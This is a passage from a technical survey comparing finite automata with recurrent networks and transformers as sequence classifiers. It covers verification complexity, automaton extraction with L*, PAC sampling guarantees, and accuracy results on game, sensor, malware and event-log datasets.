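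Further rounds multiply by more counts, and adding the results gives any polynomial of the counts, apart from a common divisor. A transformer can therefore accept exactly the traces whose counts solve a given polynomial equation. For example, if F is the number of failed logins and S the number of successful ones, fffss solves F² = 2S² + 1. An emptiness test would determine whether such an equation has any solution in whole numbers. This is Hilbert's tenth problem, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can solve it for all equations. Two layers are enough because any such equation can be rewritten as a system of quadratic equations. Whether emptiness is decidable with a single softmax layer is still open, according to *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026).

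Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues also trained transformers to classify traces by whether the number of b's was at most the k-th power of the number of a's. For k from 1 to 5, accuracy was about 99% on traces of up to 500 symbols, the lengths used in training, and 94% to 97% on traces of 501 to 1,000 symbols. The trained transformers were therefore good approximations, but the undecidability proof depends on networks that classify every trace correctly.

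### Real networks have limited precision

The undecidability theorems do not apply to any particular network on a computer, because every real network stores its numbers in a fixed number of bits and so can only be in finitely many states. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) points out that a recurrent network with D numbers of k bits each is an automaton with 2ᵏᴰ states. With 16 bits, the base-4 stack has room for only eight symbols, so the simulated Turing machine would run out of tape almost at once. Every procedure for checking a DFA therefore works for a real recurrent network too, at least in principle.

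The practical problem is the number of states. A small LSTM might have 50 hidden values and 50 cell values of 16 bits each. Its state is then 1,600 bits, which allows 2¹⁶⁰⁰ states, or about 4.4 × 10⁴⁸¹. The largest equivalence check by Heemstra and colleagues covered about 10⁹ states. The LSTM figure is an upper limit, because the network may never reach most of its possible states, and many that it does reach may lead to the same decisions on any further input. If somebody trained the LSTM on server sessions, the smallest automaton for its decisions might be the four-state login automaton. But there is no obvious way to confirm this without exploring all the reachable states.

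Limited precision doesn't remove the difficulty in theory either. A recurrent network whose values are all 0 or 1 can run a list of small DFAs side by side, with a few units for each state, and accept only if all of them accept. This network accepts some trace exactly when the DFAs all accept a common one, and Kozen proved that deciding whether they do is PSPACE-complete. The network's size grows with the sum of the DFAs' sizes, but the number of states to search can grow with their product.

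Transformers can be more compact still. Sälzer and colleagues show that emptiness becomes decidable for transformer encoders when the number of bits is fixed. If the information about positions also repeats periodically, the shortest accepted trace is at most exponentially long. Bergsträßer and colleagues constructed transformers with masking, which can hide later positions, and attention that selects exactly one position. Their size is polynomial in n, but their shortest accepted trace has at least 2^(2ⁿ) events. For n = 10, that is more than 10³⁰⁸. Each transformer checks that the trace correctly records an enormous counter increasing by one at a time.

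They prove that emptiness and equivalence are EXPSPACE-complete for these transformers, which places both problems among the hardest that can be solved with exponential memory. EXPSPACE-complete problems provably have no fast algorithm, whereas NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems are only thought unlikely to have one. Their proof does not cover transformers that use softmax attention with fixed precision, and they leave open how compact those transformers can be.

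| Classifier | Limit on the length of the shortest accepted trace | Deciding whether there is one |
|---|---|---|
| DFA with n states | n − 1 | Time proportional to the size of the table |
| Recurrent network with D numbers of k bits | 2ᵏᴰ − 1 | Decidable, but PSPACE-hard |
| Fixed-precision encoder with periodic positions | Exponential in the network's size | Decidable in nondeterministic exponential time |
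| Transformer with masking and attention to one position | Doubly exponential in the network's size | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Recurrent network or two-layer softmax transformer with unlimited precision | No computable limit | Undecidable |

In the table's decidable cases, the difficulty of a question depends much more on how much behaviour the model fits into a short description than on whether the model is neural. The product of DISC's small automata can also be too large to search, and a DFA with 10⁴⁸¹ states would be no easier to check than the LSTM. Automata are easier to check only when they are small enough to write out in full. In these cases, questions about a network can be answered in principle, but no method is guaranteed to finish in a reasonable time.

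Even this weaker statement is about the worst case. The proofs use networks designed to be hard, and networks trained on server logs may not use enormous counters. Finding the smallest automaton for a sample is also hard in the worst case, but SAT solvers often find it. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of transformer that can't encode large counters and may be easier to verify. But an auditor who starts a search on a trained network doesn't know whether the search will end, whereas the running time for a written-out DFA is known beforehand.

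A network's states are also harder to interpret. A learned automaton's states are labeled only by number, but an auditor can list each state's transitions and find a short trace that leads to it. A state of the LSTM is a list of 100 numbers, and a one-bit difference between two such lists may be irrelevant or may change the decision twenty events later.

### What can be proved about short traces

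If traces have a maximum length, an auditor can run the network on all of them. With the three symbols of the login example, there are about 21.5 million traces of up to 15 events, which a small network can feasibly process. With twenty symbols, there are more than 10¹⁹. Running every trace gives an exact proof, but only up to the maximum length, whereas a single search of a DFA covers every length.

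A cleverer method may avoid running every trace, but no known method always does. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange prove that deciding whether a transformer accepts any trace up to a given maximum length is NP-complete, with computing time measured against that length. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* shows that the opposite task, proving that a transformer never gives a certain output, is coNP-complete even for two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer and numbers of only logarithmically many bits. Confirming that a transformer gives that output on a particular input takes one run.

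If the trace length is fixed, a recurrent network can be treated as a feed-forward network, which has no loops, by copying its layer once per event. Bollig shows that for feed-forward ReLU networks, checking that no input satisfies a given set of linear conditions on inputs and outputs is coNP-complete. Verification tools for feed-forward networks have improved a great deal over the last decade, helped by an annual competition. Bergsträßer and colleagues write that transformers "remain largely out of reach".

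It is more practical to prove that a single decision is robust, meaning that small changes to the input don't reverse it. For a trace of 100 events over twenty symbols, there are 1,900 ways to replace one event, so 1,900 runs can prove that no single replacement changes the decision. Checking every combination of two replacements takes about 1.8 million more runs, and checking every combination of three takes about 1.1 billion. For a DFA with ten states, a search that tracks the state and the number of replacements so far covers all of these cases in about 80,000 steps.

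For larger sets of changes, researchers usually calculate upper and lower bounds for every value in the network. If both bounds on the output are on the same side of the threshold, the decision is robust. If they are not, the decision may still be robust, but the bounds may be too loose to show it. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange note that all the transformer verification methods they found are incomplete in this sense. They add that checking an abductive explanation is also a satisfiability problem. To confirm that certain events guarantee a transformer's decision, an auditor has to show that no combination of symbols in the other positions changes it. Brute force works when only a few positions are free, but an explanation is most useful when it leaves most of the trace free.

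### What networks represent internally

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead study a network's weights and internal vectors to work out how it computes its answers. Much of this work on sequences has used the board game Othello, because the sequence of moves determines the position on the board. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained transformers to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without showing them a board. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the contents of each square from the transformer's internal vectors. The probes made few errors on a transformer trained on synthetic games. When Li and colleagues changed the vectors to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed accordingly.

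The probes recovered what the transformer represents, which is more than its outputs alone would have shown. They did not recover the complete procedure it uses to update the board, or prove that it updates the board correctly in every game. Methods for large language models also leave much unexplained. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal steps by which a Claude model reached particular answers, and reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each analysis covered a single prompt, so even a successful one explains one decision rather than verifying a rule.

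Vafa and colleagues, whose transformers gave nearly perfect directions in Manhattan without a coherent map, also tested transformers trained on Othello. They used the Myhill–Nerode theorem to test whether a transformer's outputs, rather than its internal vectors, fit the states of the true automaton. Compression precision measures how often the transformer allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. When two histories lead to different states, some continuations are valid after only one of them. Distinction recall is the share of these continuations that the transformer also allows after only that history. Distinction precision is the share of continuations the transformer allows after only one history that are in fact valid after only that one.

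| Transformer | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The transformer trained on championship games did no better than an untrained one at recognising that two orders of moves had led to the same position. The one trained on synthetic games got almost everything right. So a transformer can learn to behave as if it had the states of an automaton, and whether it does can depend on the training data. Strong players avoid most legal moves, so championship games contain only a small part of the play that the rules allow. Ordinary server logs may also contain few of the sequences that an intruder would try.

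These scores come from samples of histories, so even a score of 1.00 is not a proof. The test also needs the true automaton for comparison. Vafa and colleagues had one because the rules of Othello and the streets of Manhattan are known. Break-ins have no such automaton, which is why people train a classifier to detect them.

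## Automata extracted from trained neural networks

One might keep a network that is accurate but hard to question, and read a surrogate automaton that is easy to question. Deriving such an automaton from a trained network is called "extraction". The automaton's value depends on how closely it matches the network. The best-known extraction methods use L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. RPNI and DISC learn from whatever labelled traces they are given, but L* selects which traces to have labelled.

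### How L* learns by asking

L* makes two kinds of query to a teacher, which can be a person or a program. A membership query checks whether a trace belongs to the language. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct. If it isn't, the teacher must supply a counterexample, which is a trace that the automaton misclassifies.

L* keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row is a history, each column is a continuation, and each cell records whether the history followed by the continuation belongs to the language. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, two histories can share a state if every continuation gives the same result for both. L* therefore assigns two histories to the same state as long as their rows are identical.

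Suppose the teacher knows the language of the login automaton, in which two failed logins in a row (ff) and a later export (x) mean a break-in. L* starts with a single column, the empty continuation. The empty trace, f, s and x are all outside the language, so their rows are identical, and L* proposes a one-state automaton that rejects everything. The teacher replies with the counterexample ffx. In one common version of the algorithm, L* now adds every ending of the counterexample as a column, which means x, fx and ffx. The row for f then differs from the row for the empty history, because ffx belongs to the language and fx does not. So f becomes a second state, and L* asks about the histories that extend it. This leads to two more new rows:

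| History | Nothing follows | x follows | fx follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | no | no | no |
| f | no | no | yes |
| ff | no | yes | yes |
| ffx | yes | yes | yes |

The column for ffx is "yes" in every row, so it does not distinguish any of the histories. Every other history L* tries has the same row as one of these four. For example, ffs has the same row as ff, so the arrow for s from that state leads back to it. L* proposes the resulting four-state automaton, which is the login automaton, and the teacher confirms it.

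If the language is regular and the teacher always answers correctly, L* finds the smallest automaton in time polynomial in the number of states, the size of the alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample. Finding the smallest automaton for a fixed sample is NP-complete, but L* avoids this because it can query the teacher on the traces that separate one state from another. Each counterexample leads to at least one new state, so L* never needs more equivalence queries than the final automaton has states.

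### A recurrent network as the teacher

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) use a trained recurrent network as the teacher. Each membership query takes only one run of the network. Equivalence queries are harder, because no algorithm can always determine whether an idealised recurrent network matches an automaton, and a real network may have far too many states to search. Weiss and colleagues therefore compare the proposed automaton with a finite approximation of the network.

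To build the rough version, they divide the space of hidden vectors into regions and treat each region as a state, an idea that Omlin and Giles had used in 1996. The first vector found in a region determines whether the region accepts and where its arrows lead. At the start, there is only one region. The program then explores the regions and the proposed automaton in parallel until it meets one of two conflicts:

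- The network and the proposed automaton classify the current trace differently. This trace is a counterexample, and the program passes it to L*.
- Two histories lead to the same region but to different states of the proposed automaton. Since L* proposes only minimal automata, some continuation leads to acceptance from one of these states and to rejection from the other. The program adds this continuation to both histories and runs them through the network. If the network disagrees with the automaton on either trace, that trace is a counterexample. If it agrees on both, the region is too coarse, and the program splits it in two.

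Every counterexample is genuine, because the program has run it on the network. If the program finds no conflict, it accepts the proposed automaton. But Weiss and colleagues point out that acceptance doesn't guarantee that the automaton is equivalent to the network, since a region can still contain vectors that the network treats differently. In one of their experiments, the program accepted a two-state automaton for a network trained on a five-state language.

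They reduce this risk by making the first split much finer than the later ones and by trying a few extra traces as counterexamples. In the extended version of the paper (2022), they ran the program without these precautions. It often accepted the first automaton that L* proposed, and the extracted automata agreed with the networks on only 54% to 75% of traces on average, depending on the type of network and language.

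### Faults in networks with perfect test results

Extraction worked well when the network had learned its language. For the extended version, Weiss and colleagues trained 180 networks on 30 random automata with 5 or 10 states, and allowed 30 seconds for each extraction. Where the networks had perfect test results, the extracted automata agreed with them on all the sampled traces of up to 1,000 symbols. Omlin and Giles's original method, which divides the space into a fixed grid, produced more than 100,000 states in 500 seconds for some of the same networks, and these automata still lacked arrows that most long traces needed.

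The more interesting cases for an auditor are networks that only seemed to have learned their language. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training traces and all 2,000 test traces correctly. Extraction showed that it also accepted 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net, none of which contains an @ sign. Each counterexample took less than four seconds to find, while a search using random traces found none in 400 seconds.

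Extraction produced seven counterexamples for this network. Three were mistakes by the network, and the other four were mistakes by the proposed automaton. Weiss and colleagues could tell them apart because they had written the definition of an address themselves. The extraction succeeded in finding faults, but it never produced an automaton that people could use to understand the network. The last one had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training traces was close to chance.

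In another test, an LSTM had to recognise traces in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, with letters scattered among them. An automaton needs only seven states for this language. The network again had perfect results on its training and test sets, and after 9.5 seconds L* proposed the correct automaton for the language. An auditor who stopped there would have known what the network was supposed to do but missed an error that the program found after another 85 seconds. The network accepted aca11, although it lacks the digits 2 to 5. At the 400-second time limit, the automaton had 118 states and agreed with the network on more than 99.9% of sampled traces. A similar experiment with simple bracketed lists ended with an automaton of 441 states, and that network accepted some lists with no closing bracket.

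L* adds a state only when the network's outputs on particular traces require it, so the 118-state automaton is large because the network had learned something much more complicated than the intended rule, not because the method is flawed. Extraction therefore gives a readable automaton mainly when the network has learned a simple rule correctly. When networks trained on random automata with ten states and ten symbols reached only 74% to 79% test accuracy, 1,000 seconds of extraction gave automata that averaged 728 to 830 states and agreed with their networks on 81% to 90% of traces.

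### What a random sample can guarantee

Running random traces through both the automaton and the network can also answer an equivalence query approximately. This method needs no access to hidden vectors, so it works for any kind of classifier, and it has a statistical guarantee.

Suppose the proposed automaton disagrees with the network on more than a share ε of traces. The probability that n independent random traces all fail to reveal this is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). To keep this probability below δ, it is enough to draw (1/ε) · ln(1/δ) traces. But L* makes several equivalence queries, and each is a new opportunity to accept a bad automaton by chance. Da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, therefore use

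n(i) = (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)

traces for the i-th query. This limits the risk at that query to δ/2ⁱ, and these risks add up to at most δ. If ε and δ are both 1%, the first query takes 530 traces and the tenth takes 1,154.

The accepted automaton is then "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, it disagrees with the network on at most a fraction ε of traces. Leslie Valiant proposed this criterion, and Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) later compared it with learning from equivalence queries.

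The guarantee applies only to traces from the distribution that supplied the sample. Suppose one session in 1,000 is a break-in and a network detects break-ins perfectly. An automaton that never raises an alarm disagrees with this network on 0.1% of sessions, so it satisfies a guarantee of 1% despite being useless as a description of the network. A smaller ε would help, but the number of traces required grows in proportion to 1/ε. Intruders also choose their actions, so their traces may not be typical of any distribution an auditor samples.

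Sampling all strings with equal probability can miss counterexamples that need a specific ending. A random string over the email network's 38 symbols ends in ".net" about once in two million draws, so it is not surprising that random sampling missed 25.net. Drawing traces to which the network assigns high probability can help, but it tends to produce long counterexamples. When Weiss and colleagues tried this on a network that had learned to generate nested brackets, the first counterexample had 57 symbols, and L* was still processing it when the 400-second limit ran out.

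Da Silva and Yovine show how misleading a restricted set of traces can be. They studied a transformer trained to recognise balanced brackets, and extracted a grammar rather than an automaton because no finite automaton can handle unlimited nesting. The older method they started from assumes that the classifier rejects every unbalanced sequence, so it never runs those sequences through the transformer. It produced a two-rule grammar that exactly describes balanced brackets. When they changed the method to include unbalanced sequences, the transformer accepted 9,535 of 12,001. The extraction algorithm chose these sequences, so the proportion does not estimate how often the transformer would fail elsewhere, but even one accepted sequence shows that the two-rule grammar did not describe the transformer.

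### Transformers and language models

A transformer has no single vector that it passes from one symbol to the next, so it is less obvious what to divide into regions. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, first train a recurrent network to imitate the transformer's final vectors and answers, then apply the method of Weiss and colleagues to that network. They tested this on BERT, a widely used type of transformer, with 16 regular languages. BERT learned 11 of them, and the automata for these agreed with it on 95% to 100% of traces. For four of the five languages that BERT failed to learn, agreement was 69% to 76%. The automata for languages that it learned poorly had around 30 states, although those languages typically need fewer than ten. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the transformer had memorised sequences instead of learning the rule.

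The intermediate network makes these results harder to interpret. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) objects that the automaton matches the recurrent network, not the transformer. It argues that the recurrent network is redundant, because any transformer that recognises a regular language must already simulate an automaton's states. It therefore extracts machines directly from transformers. One of Zhang and colleagues' results supports this concern. For the parity language, the recurrent network agreed with the transformer on 50% of traces, but the automaton extracted from it agreed with the transformer on 99.6%. It is hard to see how extraction from such a poor imitation could produce such close agreement.

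Language models predict the next symbol rather than answer yes or no, so a researcher has to decide what counts as accepting. In the extended version, Weiss and colleagues choose a probability threshold and accept a trace if the model gives each symbol and the end of the trace at least that probability. Changing the threshold can change the language. With three kinds of brackets and a threshold of 1%, they extracted a 26-state automaton that correctly handled many nested sequences. The next counterexample exposed irregularities in the network, and the automaton grew to 47 states.

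An extracted automaton can also keep the model's probabilities. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, adapt L* to extract probabilistic automata. They compare the model's predictions after different histories and tolerate small differences. With this tolerance, a first history can be close enough to a second to share a state, and the second to a third, even though the first and third are too far apart. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (2024) analyses such algorithms through the similarities and equivalences they rely on. An equivalence avoids this problem because it sorts histories into separate groups.

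When the teacher is a large language model, it can answer questions in ordinary language. *L\*LM* (2024) describes how to extract an automaton from a model given a general description of a task. The automaton can help make the task precise, but it depends on the wording of the description as well as on the model.

### Finite-state versions of control policies

A recurrent network that chooses actions, for example in a computer game, has a memory that people would like to understand. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, converted the network's memory and observations into a limited number of discrete values. They tested this on artificial tasks and six Atari games. In Pong, three memory states and ten kinds of observation were enough to play perfectly.

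Researchers usually minimise such a machine before they study it. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) argue in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that minimisation can merge states with different meanings. Minimisation treats two states as equivalent if they lead to the same actions from then on, even though the player may have reached them in different situations and for different reasons. Danesh and colleagues instead simplify the larger machine in ways that preserve the main decision points. In case studies of seven Atari games and three control tasks, they report insights that earlier analyses had missed. Likewise, the smallest automaton for a classifier may not be the easiest to understand, although it is the easiest to survey.

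### Finding faults and certifying their absence

A surrogate is most reliable for searching for traces on which the network breaks a rule. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) builds this search into L*. Each time L* proposes an automaton, the program checks it against the rule. If the check finds a trace that the automaton accepts but the rule forbids, the program runs that trace on the network. If the network accepts it too, the auditor has found a real fault. Otherwise, the trace is a counterexample that improves the automaton. In the experiments, this method found misclassified inputs faster than either random sampling or extracting a complete automaton and then checking it.

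When the extracted automaton obeys the rule, the auditor can conclude much less, because the network may still break it. If there is also a PAC guarantee, then with the stated confidence the network breaks the rule on at most a share ε of traces from the sampled distribution. This may be acceptable if the error is harmless, but it does not prove that the network never flags a session without an export. The same check would prove this if the automaton itself made the decisions.

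Explanations from the surrogate also differ in how hard they are to confirm on the network. One run of the network can confirm that it would have cleared a session if the second event had been different. But an explanation that three particular events guarantee the alarm is as hard to confirm on the network as it would be without the surrogate.

Only a proof of equivalence would remove this limit, and such a proof is possible in special cases. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) builds an automaton by following a recurrent network's hidden vectors and merging vectors into one state once they become indistinguishable. If the merged vectors are identical and every symbol leads from a known vector to a known vector, the automaton describes the network exactly. If they are only very close, the differences could grow over a long trace and change a decision.

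Rudin's objection, that a reader cannot know where an imperfect imitation is wrong, is therefore hard to answer when the automaton serves as an explanation. High agreement on sampled traces is the same kind of evidence as a test result, and the 118-state automaton shows that a network with perfect test results can still have faults. For an audit, Zhang and colleagues go too far when they write that consistently high agreement allows one to "confidently assert" that the automaton represents what the transformer learned.

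The better defence of extraction is that many organisations will use neural networks anyway, and auditors need ways to find the networks' faults. Da Silva and Yovine argue that explanations of individual predictions reveal little about a model as a whole, and a surrogate at least helps an auditor decide where to look. The network's errors on the three addresses without an @ sign are real even if the rest of the extracted automaton is wrong. Rudin's objection does not apply to this use, because the evidence comes from running the network.

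One could also accept Rudin's conclusion and let the extracted automaton make the decisions, using the network only as a step in training. But there may be better ways to get such an automaton. Umili and Capobianco compared DeepDFA, which turns into an automaton during training, with extraction from a trained recurrent network. DeepDFA was more accurate, and its automata were closer in size to the ones that generated the data.

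## How much accuracy an automaton gives up

When an automaton makes the decisions itself, its mistakes affect the people subject to those decisions. The argument's fourth premise is that the loss of accuracy, compared with the best available model, is tolerable. Shvo and colleagues ran the most direct test of this in 2020, comparing DISC with an LSTM and four simpler methods. Later studies have also tested larger networks and language models, mostly on a somewhat different task.

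### DISC and the LSTM on six datasets

The test used six datasets, each with at least seven possible labels:

- Crystal Island is an educational game in which school students investigate an illness. The label is the sub-goal that the player completes next, and each symbol combines one of 19 actions with one of 39 places.
- StarCraft contains matches between scripted players of a strategy game. The label is which of 11 scripts produced the moves.
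- ALFRED contains plans for seven types of household task, which a planning program generated for a simulated home.
- MIT-AR contains two weeks of readings from sensors on drawers, refrigerators and other objects in a home. The labels are 14 activities, such as washing dishes.
- BootCompleted and BatteryLow contain the system calls that Android malware made after a system event. The label is the malware family.

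The table gives the percentage of complete traces that each method labelled correctly, averaged over 30 runs. The 90% confidence margins are at most 2.8 points.

| Dataset | Traces | Average length | DISC | LSTM | DFA-FT | HMM | 1-gram | 2-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal Island | 893 | 52.9 | 78 | 87 | 46 | 57 | 69 | 57 |
| StarCraft | 3,872 | 14.8 | 43 | 44 | 38 | 38 | 29 | 37 |
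| ALFRED | 2,520 | 7.5 | 99 | 99 | 94 | 97 | 83 | 94 |
| MIT-AR | 283 | 9.3 | 57 | 56 | 36 | 45 | 66 | 55 |
| BootCompleted | 477 | 206.0 | 59 | 65 | 69 | 54 | 46 | 55 |
| BatteryLow | 283 | 216.2 | 60 | 70 | 73 | 52 | 35 | 54 |

DFA-FT is the exact-fitting baseline that barely compresses the prefix tree. A hidden Markov model (HMM) moves randomly between hidden states, and each state has its own probabilities of producing events. The 1-gram model uses only how often each event occurs in each class, and the 2-gram model uses pairs of consecutive events.

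DISC's accuracy was within one percentage point of the LSTM's on StarCraft, ALFRED and MIT-AR, and 6 to 10 points lower on the other three datasets. The average gap is about four points, but it is a poor guide to the gap on any one dataset. On Crystal Island, DISC mislabelled 22% of the traces and the LSTM 13%, so the automata made about 70% more mistakes. On StarCraft, where the two methods were nearly equal, both mislabelled more than half the traces.

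Shvo and colleagues noticed that the three datasets with a clear gap are also the three with the longest traces. A small automaton loses more information when a trace is long. Long traces also produce a larger prefix tree, which makes the solver's search harder, and the experiment can't separate these two causes.

The LSTM was small, with two layers of 25 or 50 hidden units each. Versions with one or four layers did worse overall. A larger network might not have done much better with only a few hundred or a few thousand traces to learn from, but the comparison didn't include one. Lutz and colleagues later cited the experiment as showing that automata can match deep LSTM networks on various tasks, which is accurate for three of the six datasets if two layers count as deep.

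### Answering early

Shvo and colleagues also tested how well DISC chooses when to answer. A correct label after t events earned 1 − t/40 points, or nothing from the 40th event onwards. The classifier had to answer once, when this reward multiplied by its confidence was highest. For example, a classifier that is 60% confident after ten events and 80% confident after twenty should answer after ten, because 0.75 · 0.6 = 0.45 is higher than 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.40. A classifier with badly calibrated confidence loses points by answering at the wrong time.

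| Dataset | DISC | LSTM | 1-gram | 2-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFRED | 0.840 | 0.855 | 0.703 | 0.792 |
| StarCraft | 0.337 | 0.341 | 0.194 | 0.273 |
| BootCompleted | 0.203 | 0.218 | 0.113 | 0.157 |

Over 20 runs, the LSTM was slightly ahead of DISC on all three datasets, but their confidence intervals overlap each time, so DISC gives up little here. The test was easier than real monitoring, however, because it timed each classifier's answer using the classifier's confidence at every later point in the trace, which a hospital monitor wouldn't have yet. The results also leave out Crystal Island and BatteryLow, where the LSTM had its largest leads on complete traces.

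### Larger automata and the malware data

On both malware datasets, the most accurate method was DFA-FT, which beat even the LSTM. Like DISC, it learns one state machine per class, but the machines are much larger:

| Dataset | States per model, DISC | States per model, DFA-FT | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal Island | 3.9 | 166.6 | DISC, by 32 points |
| StarCraft | 8.8 | 170.4 | DISC, by 5 |
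| ALFRED | 5.1 | 26.8 | DISC, by 5 |
| MIT-AR | 3.0 | 18.3 | DISC, by 21 |
| BootCompleted | 9.7 | 321.3 | DFA-FT, by 10 |
| BatteryLow | 8.9 | 325.1 | DFA-FT, by 13 |

With at least seven malware families, DFA-FT's classifier has more than 2,200 states. Each unresolved state also has a probability, which is the share of training traces through that state that belong to the family, and the classifier picks the family with the highest probability. Every part is visible, and a person could still work out any single label by hand, but hardly anyone would read the whole classifier.

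The way DFA-FT builds its states may explain why it did so well. It collapses a branch of the tree only if all the traces in it have the same label, so each remaining state represents an opening that the family shares with some other malware. BootCompleted had only about 320 such openings per family, in a dataset of roughly 98,000 events. This suggests that the opening calls usually identify the family, and that DFA-FT works much like a list of known openings. Such a list is accurate as long as the malware doesn't change, but a program that made one extra call at the start would follow a different branch.

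Memorising how sequences begin failed badly on the Crystal Island and MIT-AR datasets, where people behave unpredictably and sensors are noisy. Shvo and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which means learning chance patterns in the training data that do not recur. Extra states therefore improve accuracy only if the data contain regularities they can capture.

DISC shows the same trade-off on a smaller scale. On the malware data, Shvo and colleagues got better results with a limit of ten states than with five, though they thought the five-state automata might be easier for people to interpret. The automata for BootCompleted averaged 9.7 states, just below the higher limit, so raising it further might have helped. An auditor who limits automata to ten states may be giving up accuracy a larger one could provide, and the LSTM's score isn't enough to determine how much.

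### What a few states cannot store

On the household sensor data, the 1-gram model, which ignores order, was right 66% of the time, about ten points more than either DISC or the LSTM. The dataset has only 283 traces for 14 activities, or about 20 per activity, which is very little for learning anything about order. DISC's automata here averaged three states and fewer than two arrows between different states. Most of them can therefore check for little more than one or two particular sensor events, whereas the 1-gram model adds up evidence from every event in the trace.

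An automaton can also combine evidence from many events, but it may need an enormous number of states. Suppose that a label depends on whether all 20 sensors have fired at least once, in any order. A person could record which sensors have fired so far with 20 tick boxes, but an automaton needs a separate state for each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sets. This is because, for any two sets, some sequence of further events would complete one but not the other.

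No finite automaton can count without limit, as the Myhill–Nerode theorem shows, or handle unlimited nesting, in which each opening event needs its own closing event, as with brackets or function calls in a program. A finite automaton can recognize nested traces if their depth is limited, but it may have to be very large. If three functions can call one another up to ten levels deep, there are 88,573 possible lists of unfinished calls, and the automaton needs a state for each.

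A better choice of symbols can remove some of these limits. If a program counts failed logins and emits a special symbol at the hundredth, the automaton needs two states instead of 101. The auditor then has to check that program as well, because the counting takes place outside the automaton.

### Turning measurements into symbols

Wind speeds, heart rates and video have no natural alphabet, so someone must convert them into symbols before an ordinary automaton can read them. This conversion can reduce accuracy before learning starts. For wind speeds, Hammerschmidt and colleagues describe using either a clustering program to group similar values or thresholds that mean something to an engineer, such as the speed at which a turbine starts. The engineering thresholds would be easier to explain, but they may not fall where the behaviour of the data changes.

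Video must be simplified much more. *DeepDFA: Injecting Temporal Logic in Deep Learning for Sequential Subsymbolic Applications* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) describes each frame of surveillance footage of two people by nine yes/no facts: whether each person is inactive, active, walking or running, and whether the two are close together. Exactly one of the four activity labels applies to each person, so only 32 of the 2⁹ = 512 combinations are possible. These 32 symbols are enough for a three-state automaton to distinguish "meeting", "moving together" and "no event". All other information in the picture is lost, including the exact distance between the two people.

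Signal temporal logic (STL) keeps more of this information. It extends temporal logic to measurements, with formulas such as "the temperature reaches 25 degrees within ten minutes". A series of measurements makes each formula true or false, and also gives it a robustness, a number that indicates how clearly the series satisfies or violates the formula. If the highest temperature in those ten minutes is 24.9 degrees, the robustness is −0.1, and if it is 15 degrees, the robustness is −10. An automaton whose only temperature symbols were "below 25" and "25 or above" would not distinguish the two cases.

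Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Stars*, build a classifier called STELLE on this idea. It generates a varied collection of short STL formulas, measures how each series relates to each formula, and learns which formulas matter for which label. The paper reports competitive accuracy on real-world benchmarks. The formulas are readable, but a trained model weighs them to reach the label, so an auditor also has to examine how it weighs them. Because STELLE classifies numeric series, its results are little evidence of how an automaton would compare on traces of symbols.

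### Event logs, transformers and language models

Most of the recent comparisons on symbolic data concern next-event prediction, in which a model reads the beginning of a trace and predicts the event that follows. Companies use it to anticipate the next step in processes such as handling an application. In *Promoting Simple Agents*, Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026) tested models on this task using five real event logs. Their automata are n-gram models, in which each state is the list of the last n − 1 events and stores how often each event came next. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for a 5-gram model, an LSTM with two layers of 128 units, and a transformer with a single layer.

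| Log | Kinds of event | Events | 5-gram | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 16 | 15,214 | 62.5 | 64.9 | 62.9 |
| BPI 2012 | 24 | 262,200 | 84.8 | 85.9 | 85.8 |
| BPI 2013 | 13 | 65,533 | 72.6 | 73.9 | 73.7 |
| BPI 2017 | 26 | 1,202,267 | 87.0 | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| BPI 2018 | 41 | 2,514,266 | 71.9 | 82.1 | 79.9 |

On four of the logs, the 5-gram was at most 2.5 points behind the LSTM, so Bollig and colleagues are fair to call the accuracy of n-grams comparable to that of neural networks there. On BPI 2018, it was ten points behind. Combining n-grams of several lengths narrowed that gap to about six points, and one such combination beat the LSTM on the Sepsis log.

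These automata have many states. With 16 kinds of event, there are 16⁴ = 65,536 possible lists of the last four events, although most never occur in a log of 15,214 events. Each state has an obvious meaning, unlike the numbered states of a learned DFA. Longer memory also requires more data. On artificial traces with random elements, the n-grams' accuracy fell sharply once the lists were so long that few of them occurred often enough to give reliable frequencies. With four times as much data, accuracy held up for longer lists before falling.

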